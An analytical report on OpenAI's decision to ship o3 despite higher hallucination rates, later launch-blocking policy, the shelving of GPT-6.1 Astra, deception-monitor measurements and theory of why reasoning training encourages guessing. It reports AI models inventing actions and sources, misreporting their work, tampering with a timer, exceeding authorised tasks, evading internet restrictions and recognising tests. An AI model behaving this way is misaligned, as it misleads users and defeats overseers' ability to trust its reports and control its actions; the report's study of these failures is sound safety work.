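OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the tests that could stop a launch, which it calls "blocking evaluations", mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception had been "used more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". This is the closest thing to a direct explanation of the April release. OpenAI had the PersonQA result, which was worse than before, and treated it as a measure of progress.

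The wording leaves room for exceptions, and OpenAI's leaders could presumably have held a model back for any reason, but no rule required them to. On the tests that could block a release, such as those for refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, o3 performed about as well as o1.

### Reasons to ship and reasons to wait

OpenAI did not say in the card how it had weighed the hallucination scores against the models' benefits. Outsiders have to infer the case for release from what the company knew, and that case was fairly good.

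o3 was more capable than o1, and the evidence for this did not come only from OpenAI. METR estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, and found abilities beyond those of any other public model. Someone who wants help debugging a program gains a lot from such a model, especially one that can run code as it reasons, and loses little if it is worse at remembering birthdays. Even on PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1.

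The known harm also looked small, which made the case for iterative deployment relatively strong for these models. A user can check many factual answers in a minute or two, and a model with web search can supply the sources. Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its tests of scheming (pursuing a hidden goal against the wishes of developers or users), and thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. OpenAI disclosed the higher hallucination rates on PersonQA on launch day, so researchers and business customers could take them into account.

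One argument for waiting is that OpenAI did not know why o3 did worse on questions about people, so it had little basis for predicting whether o3 would also do worse on questions about drug doses or case law. It could reasonably expect most errors to be harmless, but only because of what people usually ask a chatbot.

OpenAI also announced no remedy for hallucination and only called for more research. Elsewhere in the card, it usually followed a risk with a step it had taken to address it. For example, it had trained the models to refuse to identify people in photographs and taught them which instructions take priority when a developer's conflict with OpenAI's own. The models could also decline to call the image generator if a prompt seemed to break the rules.

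Disclosure in a system card helps ordinary users much less than it helps researchers. The card is a long technical document, and presumably most people who used o3 never opened it. OpenAI put even its warning to everyday users in a summary of Apollo's deception tests, where they were very unlikely to find it.

Users could not check everything either, and fabricated actions were the hardest to check. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that, without proper monitoring, a model might, for example, mislead someone about its own mistake and leave them with faulty code.

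OpenAI had options between shipping the models as they were and cancelling them. It could have trained o3 to abstain more often, though this would have taken time and might have made the model somewhat less accurate. It could also have told users inside ChatGPT that o3 was more likely than o1 to invent facts about people. ChatGPT already carried a general notice that it can make mistakes, but that notice also covered o1, so users could not learn from it that o3 was worse in this respect. Adding a specific warning would have taken almost no effort. Releasing the models was defensible given what OpenAI knew, but the lack of a warning where users would see it is much harder to defend.

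### Was OpenAI in too much of a hurry?

Five days before the release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, and that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which relayed the report the same day. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats the newspaper's comparison of six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. The sources attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

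Some of the public record fits this account. METR's work on earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, longer than "days" might suggest but far less than six months. OpenAI also kept adding to the system card after the launch, including a whole section on the models' chains of thought, which is marked as added on 24 April. This suggests OpenAI was still finishing its public report when it released the models, though it may have done the underlying tests earlier.

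OpenAI gave its own explanation for the faster pace in the Preparedness Framework, four days after the newspaper's report. It wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, and so release them more often. It therefore wanted tests fast enough for this schedule, with occasional deeper studies to check that they were still reliable. This plan reasonably answers the charge that less time means less safety, provided the deeper studies take place. The framework also confirms that the schedule had sped up, but not that OpenAI was rushing to keep up with rivals, a claim that comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

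Even if those sources are right, short testing doesn't explain why the models were released with the hallucination problem, because OpenAI had already found it. The concern The Decoder relays is about misuse of the models for biological or security-related purposes, not factual errors. Competition could help explain why OpenAI didn't wait, since more time might have let it find the cause or fix the problem through training. This motive is plausible, but no document from the launch confirms it.

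According to OpenAI's summary of METR's findings, outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety by testing it after training has finished, and tests during development may also be needed. A few extra weeks before release would not have solved this problem. The same could apply to hallucination. If OpenAI had compared versions of o3 throughout its training, it might have seen when the error rate began to rise and had a better chance of finding out why. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this.

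### The rule OpenAI adopted in May

OpenAI changed its policy on hallucination within three weeks of releasing o3, but it did so because of a different model, GPT-4o, the ordinary chatbot that most people used in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

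In its post of 2 May, OpenAI described how this happened. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and called that decision "the wrong call" in the post.

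OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good. It also said it would explain known limitations when announcing smaller updates to ChatGPT, as it said it already did with major launches.

After this change, the people reviewing a launch were supposed to consider whether a bad hallucination score was a reason to stop it, where previously such a score had been a problem for researchers to work on. OpenAI's older tests already covered harms well below the catastrophic level, but now faults that appear without any malicious user could also block a launch.

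It is unclear whether the new policy would have stopped o3. OpenAI set no maximum hallucination rate and did not say how much worse a model could be than its predecessor. A reviewer could have considered whether o3's PersonQA result should block the launch, decided that the model's other improvements outweighed it, and approved the launch without breaking the promise. The post does not mention o3 or o4-mini or announce a new review of either.

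OpenAI had measured o3's hallucination rate before launch and kept the model in service, but it withdrew the GPT-4o update over sycophancy, which it had no launch test for. It probably treated the two cases differently because sycophancy was easier to notice. After two days of monitoring, including reading user feedback, OpenAI saw that the GPT-4o update was faulty. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours and sacrificed little. An invented fact is much harder for a user to notice, and going back from o3 to o1 would have removed the abilities that o3 was released to provide.

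The GPT-4o case supports iterative deployment better than the o3 case does. Public use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company reversed it within days. OpenAI also drew a general lesson that covered other faults, and the hallucination gate is part of that lesson. But the o3 result had been available for longer, and there is no sign that it would have led to a new rule by itself.

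### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI did stop a launch because of a model's behaviour. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its then flagship GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was an agent, which can carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision. OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the release, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal story.

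Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. One improvement was that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

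Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. The news reports do not identify who made the decision, and they do not include the test scores or the standard the model had to meet. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

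The nearest parallel to this in April 2025 is o3's tendency to fabricate actions, rather than the hallucination that PersonQA measures. Outside testers had documented that tendency before launch, and most of the evidence on such behaviour in the o3 card came from Apollo and METR. OpenAI had since built many tests of its own for this kind of fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 20 pages on alignment, with tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users about code or a broken search tool. By September 2026, OpenAI was much better able to notice that a new model was less honest about its work than the last one.

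The stakes were also higher because OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the level that requires safeguards even during development. GPT-6.1 Astra very likely belonged at the same level, since its smaller relative GPT-6.1 Terra did. A clause in the Preparedness Framework that had been irrelevant to o3 applies to models rated High or Critical in a tracked area. If testers find that such a model tends to undermine OpenAI's safeguards, including through deception, the safeguards must still hold. A false report from an agent that can break into computer systems may hide an attack, which is more serious than the nuisance of a chatbot's false report about a prime number.

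OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny. That summer, hundreds of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and investigators later found that its agents had used similar methods against United Nations and Australian government systems. Training of its most advanced models was on hold after another agent got around internet restrictions. Asianet Newsable also reported that a Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI would have found it very hard to justify releasing an agent that had just exceeded its authority in the company's own tests.

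OpenAI was under commercial pressure to launch. Anthropic, its main rival, launched a new model on the day the news broke, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI gave up a product launch despite this pressure, which is some evidence that its safety review had real power.

The hold covered only part of the GPT-6.1 family. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it described as more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

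The November release looks much like the one in April 2025. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It released them while still investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Early tests also showed that the models had become easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI changed their refusal limits before launch to address this. Jailbreaks had been a reason to block a launch since before o3. For the omissions in the models' reports, OpenAI instead offered disclosure and further research, as it had for o3's hallucinations.

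OpenAI may have applied the same standard in both decisions. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was far less honest than its predecessor and GPT-6.2 Astra only slightly less, or perhaps the decisive problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its authority. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the scores and the threshold for release. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If so, a model could pass a launch test without being any more honest in use.

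OpenAI's process clearly changed between April 2025 and September 2026. The company promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, built tests to detect it, and then held back an important product partly because of it. But the hold came almost 17 months after the promise, when the models were much more dangerous and the company was facing a court motion and a Senate hearing. Greater danger justifies a stricter standard, and the Preparedness Framework calls for one, but public pressure is a less dependable reason because it can fade while the danger remains. The GPT-6.2 release makes it harder to believe that OpenAI now has a firm rule against releasing a model less honest than the last. More likely, its leaders weigh honesty against a model's other merits each time, as they were free to do with o3, but now with better tests and a stated commitment to take the results seriously.

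## What public use revealed that testing had not

By launch day, OpenAI's quiz scores and the outside testers' transcripts had shown that o3 got facts wrong and claimed to have done things it had not done. They did not show how often this happened in people's ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. In the 113 days between the launches of o3 and GPT-5, users posted many more examples, and OpenAI measured how often these errors occurred. The measured rates were more valuable than the examples, and OpenAI could probably have obtained them without a full public release.

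### What users and the press reported

Complaints appeared within days. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported in *Weekend Links #12* that o3 had invented facts three times in about ten hours of use. Once, while drafting an email for him, it wrote that he had done something he had never done or talked about doing.

*o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected similar reports. When one user was looking for a place to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to check details about a café. When an alternate for a Fulbright grant asked about his chances, o3 told him that about a third of alternates succeed, and cited private chats and in-person question sessions among its sources. OpenAI's staff were reading such posts. When a user complained that o3's visible reasoning included a proposal to fabricate an answer to satisfy him, Stephen McAleer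 of OpenAI replied, "We are working on it!"

These reports covered a slightly wider range of tasks than Transluce's study, which had concentrated on code that o3 claimed to have run. Users saw the same behavior when planning trips and writing emails. They also learned when to trust the model. Wildeford kept o3 as his default because he thought it had the most raw intelligence, but he advised checking its output more often and preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 where reliability mattered most. OpenAI considers this kind of adaptation one benefit of releasing models early.

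Anecdotes are a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates, because people post the most absurd failures and may never notice the subtle ones. thezvi wrote that o3 didn't seem to lie to him, then added that it had made up an answer about summer camps right after he sent that off.

Many of the false claims could hardly have fooled anyone. A commenter on the copy of *o3 Is a Lying Liar* on the discussion forum LessWrong described o3 claiming to have spent a weekend reading documents it had processed in 36 seconds. Such a claim does little direct harm. The invented line in Wildeford's email was more dangerous because a recipient would have had no reason to doubt it.

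The press mostly spread figures that OpenAI had already published. Simon Willison noticed on 21 April that the card's section on hallucination was getting a lot of attention. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* relays a New York Times report based on the PersonQA and SimpleQA scores. OpenAI's Gaby Raila told the Times that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. By late June, Fortune (2025) was linking deceptive behaviour to reasoning models in general.

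This coverage led OpenAI to say publicly that it was working on a remedy, which the system card had not mentioned. It probably also reached many users who would never open a system card, but it added no evidence about o3.

### How often o3 was wrong in ordinary use

OpenAI published its first figures on factual accuracy in everyday use on 7 August, in the GPT-5 card. It gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web. A second language model, also with web access, checked the factual claims in each response and marked minor and major errors. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with this grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people missed.

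OpenAI gave these results for the two older models in the comparison:

| Measure | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims containing an error | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 6.8 |

On PersonQA, o3 was wrong about a third of the time. On ordinary questions, with web search, about one in eight of its claims was wrong. The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, but PersonQA was clearly a poor guide to what a typical user would see. More than a fifth of o3's responses still contained a major error, which is a lot for a model that could look things up.

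More surprisingly, o3 and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate in everyday use, even though o3 had done better on PersonQA, which tests recall of facts about people. On that test, o3 answered 33% of questions wrongly and GPT-4o 52%. In everyday use, each model made roughly one wrong claim per response, out of about 8.8 claims for o3 and 7.8 for GPT-4o.

The chart has no figure for o1, so it can't be used to check the rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 that OpenAI found on its quizzes. In ordinary use, o3 may have been much worse than o1, or the difference may have nearly disappeared once both could search.

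The 75% agreement is weaker support for these error rates than it sounds. If 12.7% of claims are wrong, a grader that marked every claim correct would agree with a perfect judge 87% of the time. OpenAI may have given people a sample with more errors, which would make 75% better evidence, but the card does not describe the sample. The exact error rates are therefore uncertain, but comparisons between models are more reliable because the same grader checked them all and its mistakes should affect them similarly.

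### How often it deceived users

A web search can't show whether a model really ran the code it claims to have run, so OpenAI used a monitor that read the model's chain of thought, where a plan to invent a result may appear in plain words. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses.

OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor flags. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag 48, of which about 39 would be real cases. If those 39 are 84% of all the real cases, there are about 46 in total:

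true rate ≈ 4.8% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 4.6%

If OpenAI's estimates of the monitor's precision and recall hold on real traffic, the false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out. But those estimates come from a separate internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, and precision depends heavily on how common deception is in the set. If 10% of the internal set was deceptive, a precision of 81% would mean that the monitor wrongly flags about 2.2% of honest conversations. If it wrongly flagged the same share on real traffic, false alarms would account for nearly half of its flags, and the true rate of deception would be about 3.2%. If it raised no false alarms on real traffic, the true rate would be 5.7%. A range of 3% to 6% seems reasonable, provided that recall was about as good on real conversations as on the internal set.

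Even the middle of that range is high for a product people use every day. At 4.6%, if the risk is the same and independent for each response, someone who reads 15 responses has about an even chance of seeing at least one deceptive one. But some of these cases were minor, since OpenAI counts leaving out citations that the model's instructions required as a form of deception. The monitor could miss deception that left no trace in the chain of thought.

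The monitoring results were the most useful thing OpenAI published about o3 after its release. Transluce had shown that the model fabricated actions, but not how often. The monitor showed that deception of some kind was routine in ordinary conversations.

### Where each finding came from

Public use can also provide evidence about what a model does not do. On 27 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it and Anthropic had run their own safety tests on each other's released models that summer. Anthropic saw concerning behaviour from every model in simulations but judged none egregiously misaligned. It added that the models' time in deployment gave it some assurance that further major surprises were unlikely. Only wide use can give much assurance of this kind, because the public tries far more things than a panel of testers.

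The table sorts the main findings about o3 by source. A limited release here means giving the model to a few thousand people who know it is unfinished.

| Finding | Date | Who made it | Source | Would a limited release have yielded it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More false answers than o1 on PersonQA | By 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | Internal test | No release needed |
| False account of its use of computing credits | Before launch | Apollo Research | Outside tester with early access | No release needed |
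| Tampering with a timer | Before launch | METR | Outside tester with early access | No release needed |
| Invented code runs | Before launch | Transluce | Outside tester with early access | No release needed |
| Invented phone calls, private sources and personal history | April 2025 | Wildeford and other users | Public use | Yes, within days |
| Errors in 12.7% of claims and major errors in 22.0% of responses | Published 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | Production-like traffic | Yes, if testers asked ordinary questions |
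| Deception flagged in 4.8% of responses | Published 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | Production-like traffic | Yes, on the same condition |
| No further major surprises after months of use | Published August 2025 | Anthropic | Public use | Only in part |

The two traffic measurements needed few conversations. A fault that affects 4.8% of responses will appear about 480 times in 10,000, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. A thousand people sending ten messages each would supply that many responses. A developer would need about 600,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a much rarer fault, one that occurs once in 200,000 responses, but none of the known faults in o3 was nearly that rare.

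### What the release cost

Users described only small losses. One of thezvi's readers spent 90 minutes on a task that turned out to be impossible, following instructions that referred to buttons and functions that didn't exist. Wildeford noticed the false line in his draft email.

Serious harm is much harder to trace to a particular model. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented, and a fault like o3's could easily produce such a filing. But ChatGPT offered several models in the spring of 2025, and GPT-4o, which most people used, also made up facts. Unless the lawyer kept the conversation or named the model, nobody can attribute a filing from those months to o3 or o4-mini. Harm from bad medical or financial advice is hard to trace for the same reason. A shortage of cases that name o3 would therefore be weak evidence that it did no serious harm.

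OpenAI's rates imply that about 220,000 of every million o3 responses contained a major factual error and roughly 46,000 were deceptive. The GPT-5 card does not give the number of responses o3 produced, so outsiders can't calculate the totals.

The extra harm also depends on what people would have used otherwise. If they had used GPT-4o, about 206,000 responses per million would have contained a major error, only 14,000 fewer than with o3, and they would have received about 900,000 fewer correct claims. On factual errors alone, switching from GPT-4o to o3 did users little harm. For people who would have stayed with o1, the extra harm is unknown. The extra harm from deception is also unknown for people who would have used GPT-4o, because it writes no chain of thought for a monitor to check.

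### Would a smaller release have been enough?

OpenAI had already released a relative of o3 in stages. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes deep research, a tool for long web investigations that ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI did further human and automated testing before giving more people access, so staged access was practical. But deep research did not resemble o3 closely enough to be a good trial for it. OpenAI had optimised deep research for web browsing, whereas o3's strangest fabrications came when it lacked the tool or information it needed.

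Longer outside testing would probably have produced more transcripts like Transluce's, but it would not have shown OpenAI how often the models hallucinated in everyday use, because testers deliberately look for failures. OpenAI's own employees could have supplied plenty of conversations, but mostly about the work of an AI company, and they know better than most people when to doubt a model.

OpenAI could have found the faults it later targeted in GPT-5's training without any of these methods. It built training tasks around settings where earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive, such as broken search tools and questions about an image the user had failed to attach. It doesn't say whether it first saw these failures in public conversations or in its own tests, but they are easy to reproduce deliberately. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about them, o3 gave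 deceptive answers 87% of the time.

The best alternative to a public release is to replay old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. Graders counted how often the model misbehaved, and the team used that count to forecast its behavior after public launch. After the launch, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

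GPT-5.2, the predecessor of GPT-5.4, misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The replay forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. A developer with that forecast would have expected this kind of dishonesty to roughly triple.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method did badly on fabricated facts, which Williams and colleagues define as information a model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 127 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 322. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been much more accurate. The team also improved its method after GPT-5.4 was public, although it finalized the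 new forecasts before looking at the results.

Errors of that size would matter little for a fault as common as o3's. If a replay had given 3% or 7% instead of the monitor's 4.8%, OpenAI would still have learned that deception was routine.

OpenAI may have been able to do this in April 2025, months before it described the method publicly. The main obstacle might have been the lack of a good grader. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) found that o1 was not capable enough to diagnose unknown faults from real conversations, and that o3 and GPT-5 did better. But deception was a known fault, and known faults are easier to look for. OpenAI had already used GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's responses to artificial prompts, so it mainly needed to replace those prompts with real ones. It did something close to that for GPT-5, measuring a near-final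 version on representative conversations and publishing the results on launch day. It piloted similar estimates for a wider range of behaviour with GPT-5.4 and repeated them before releasing GPT-5.5.

An outside group with early access to o3 could have tried the same exercise using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

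Sheahan makes the best case for learning from the public, arguing that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and that users' reactions can reveal them. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the code deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran it and complained of losing everything. Another user waited hours for work that the model had falsely promised to do in the background. Neither complaint would appear in a replay that stops after one response.

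Sheahan's examples aren't attributed to o3, and none of the published faults in o3 required this kind of detection. o3's fabrications were frequent, and individual users found them within hours. OpenAI would have learned nearly as much about those faults from a few thousand testers or a replay of old conversations as it did from the full release.

The replay does depend on earlier releases, though. OpenAI had real conversations to run through o3 only because the public had used o1 and GPT-4o. It already had those conversations in April 2025, so it had the means to test o3 privately.

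## Why reasoning training produced more false answers

OpenAI could have learned how often o3 made things up by replaying old conversations, but not why. Any explanation for the rise must involve something that changed between o1 and o3. Several causes that people proposed in 2025 applied equally to o1, so they can't explain the rise on their own.

### The proposed causes

OpenAI said in April that o3 makes more claims overall, but that doesn't explain why it does. Something in training must have led o3 to answer 92 of every 100 PersonQA questions, compared with 63 for o1.

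Transluce, the lab that found o3 claiming to have run code when it had not, suspected that outcome-based reinforcement learning was a cause. This training encourages guessing because a guess can raise the score but never lower it. It could also encourage fabricated actions, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives full credit for a correct one whether or not the model ran the test it describes.

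Training with tools may be another cause. OpenAI taught o3 to search the web and run code while reasoning, and attempts that reported a program's output presumably scored well. The model may keep reporting output even when a user gives it no code tool. Similarly, a model that has learned to look up facts before answering may keep answering when it can't search, and o3 probably couldn't search on PersonQA. One strength of this explanation is that o3's training with tools was new. But Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini also claimed to have used code tools more often than the GPT models did, so o3's training with tools didn't start the habit, though it may have made it worse.

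Transluce also suggested that some false answers arise because OpenAI deletes a reasoning model's chain of thought after each reply. If the user then asks how the model arrived at a number, the model has access to the number but not the work behind it, so it has to either say the work is missing or make something up. This could explain the excuses o3 gave about its prime number, but not its first false claim in that conversation, which came before anything had been deleted, or errors on a quiz where each question stands alone. OpenAI deleted o1's chains of thought as well.

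Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. Models sometimes claim to have done things that are beyond their abilities, and Halstead and Westover found that a reasoning model's chain of thought often shows that the deception is intentional. They suggest that this is a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules of conduct before replying, though they also list rival hypotheses and experiments that could separate them. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment on o1.

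### What OpenAI's theory proves about pretraining

The most developed explanation is in a September 2025 theory paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They give a mathematical account of how errors begin in pretraining and an argument for why later training fails to remove them.

The mathematics links writing statements to judging them. Suppose someone shows a model a series of statements and asks whether each is valid. Half come from the training text, which the theory assumes is free of falsehoods. The other half are picked at random from all plausible false statements. If a model can't tell the two halves apart, it will have trouble writing only true statements.

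To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as the judge. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that this judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of the model's own output that is false. Then:

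err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they appear in the training text.

The judge can make two kinds of error, and both imply that the model writes falsehoods. If the judge accepts some false statements, the model writes each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so their share of its output is at least as large as their share of the pool of errors. If the judge rejects true statements, a share of the training text lies below the threshold, and an equal share of the model's output does too, to within δ. True statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false. The factor of 2 appears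 because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid replies to errors, |V|/|E|, is then about 0.5%, which hardly matters.

δ can matter a great deal. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. If the training text gives a real answer 80% of the time, this model has a δ of 0.8, and the bound no longer requires any errors at all. So the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It requires errors only from a model that matches its training text reasonably well and can't tell true statements from false ones.

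Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were large, one could bring the model closer to its training text by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by one constant and rescaling the rest so that the total stays 1. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

Their second result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while a stranger's may appear once, in an obituary. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. With a probability of at least 99%:

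err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The result assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated how much remains unseen from the share of a sample made up of things seen only once.

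Kalai and colleagues give the example of a text in which 20% of birthday facts appear only once, and conclude that a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out correction terms, which lower the bound to about 8% minus δ with a million training examples and about 18% minus δ with 100 million. The simple version is therefore a fair summary for large collections of text. They also prove that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the share of facts that appear only once, so the bound is nearly the best possible for facts of this kind.

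*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, contains an earlier version of this result that uses an unusual definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on that framework, explains that a fact there is any statement the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote something true that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper defines validity independently of the training text, but it still has to assume that everything in that text is valid. Real text contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to increase error rates.

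Reasoning can correct an error when the question contains everything needed to answer it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from the same base, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably counts one D. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

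Both theorems describe base models. OpenAI put o1 and o3 through reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can change a model's calibration, as it did for GPT-4. The theorems could explain a difference between o1 and o3 only if o3's base model contained less information about the subjects of the tests. That seems unlikely, since o3 got more questions right on both PersonQA and SimpleQA.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

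The second part of the theory concerns scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

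Their remedy is to choose a confidence target *t*, state it in the question, and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score of a guess at three levels of confidence, compared with 0 for abstaining.

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
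|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong only) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

Some school and university entrance exams already penalise wrong answers, and the SimpleQA paper proposed a penalty in 2024. Kalai and colleagues also propose telling the model the confidence target, the level of confidence it needs before answering. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best if the penalty is high, and one that guesses more scores best if it is low, so no imperfect model is best overall. Stating the target in the question lets one model adjust its behaviour to each target and score best at all of them.

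They also looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while most of the prominent tests reward guessing.

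The step from tests to training is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A public test can influence a model only through its developer, who might, for example, use similar scoring as a training reward, or train several versions and keep the one that scores highest. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't show that either happened with any OpenAI model.

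### Experiments with the reward

Other researchers have tested whether such a reward produces guessing, using small models that anyone can download and retrain.

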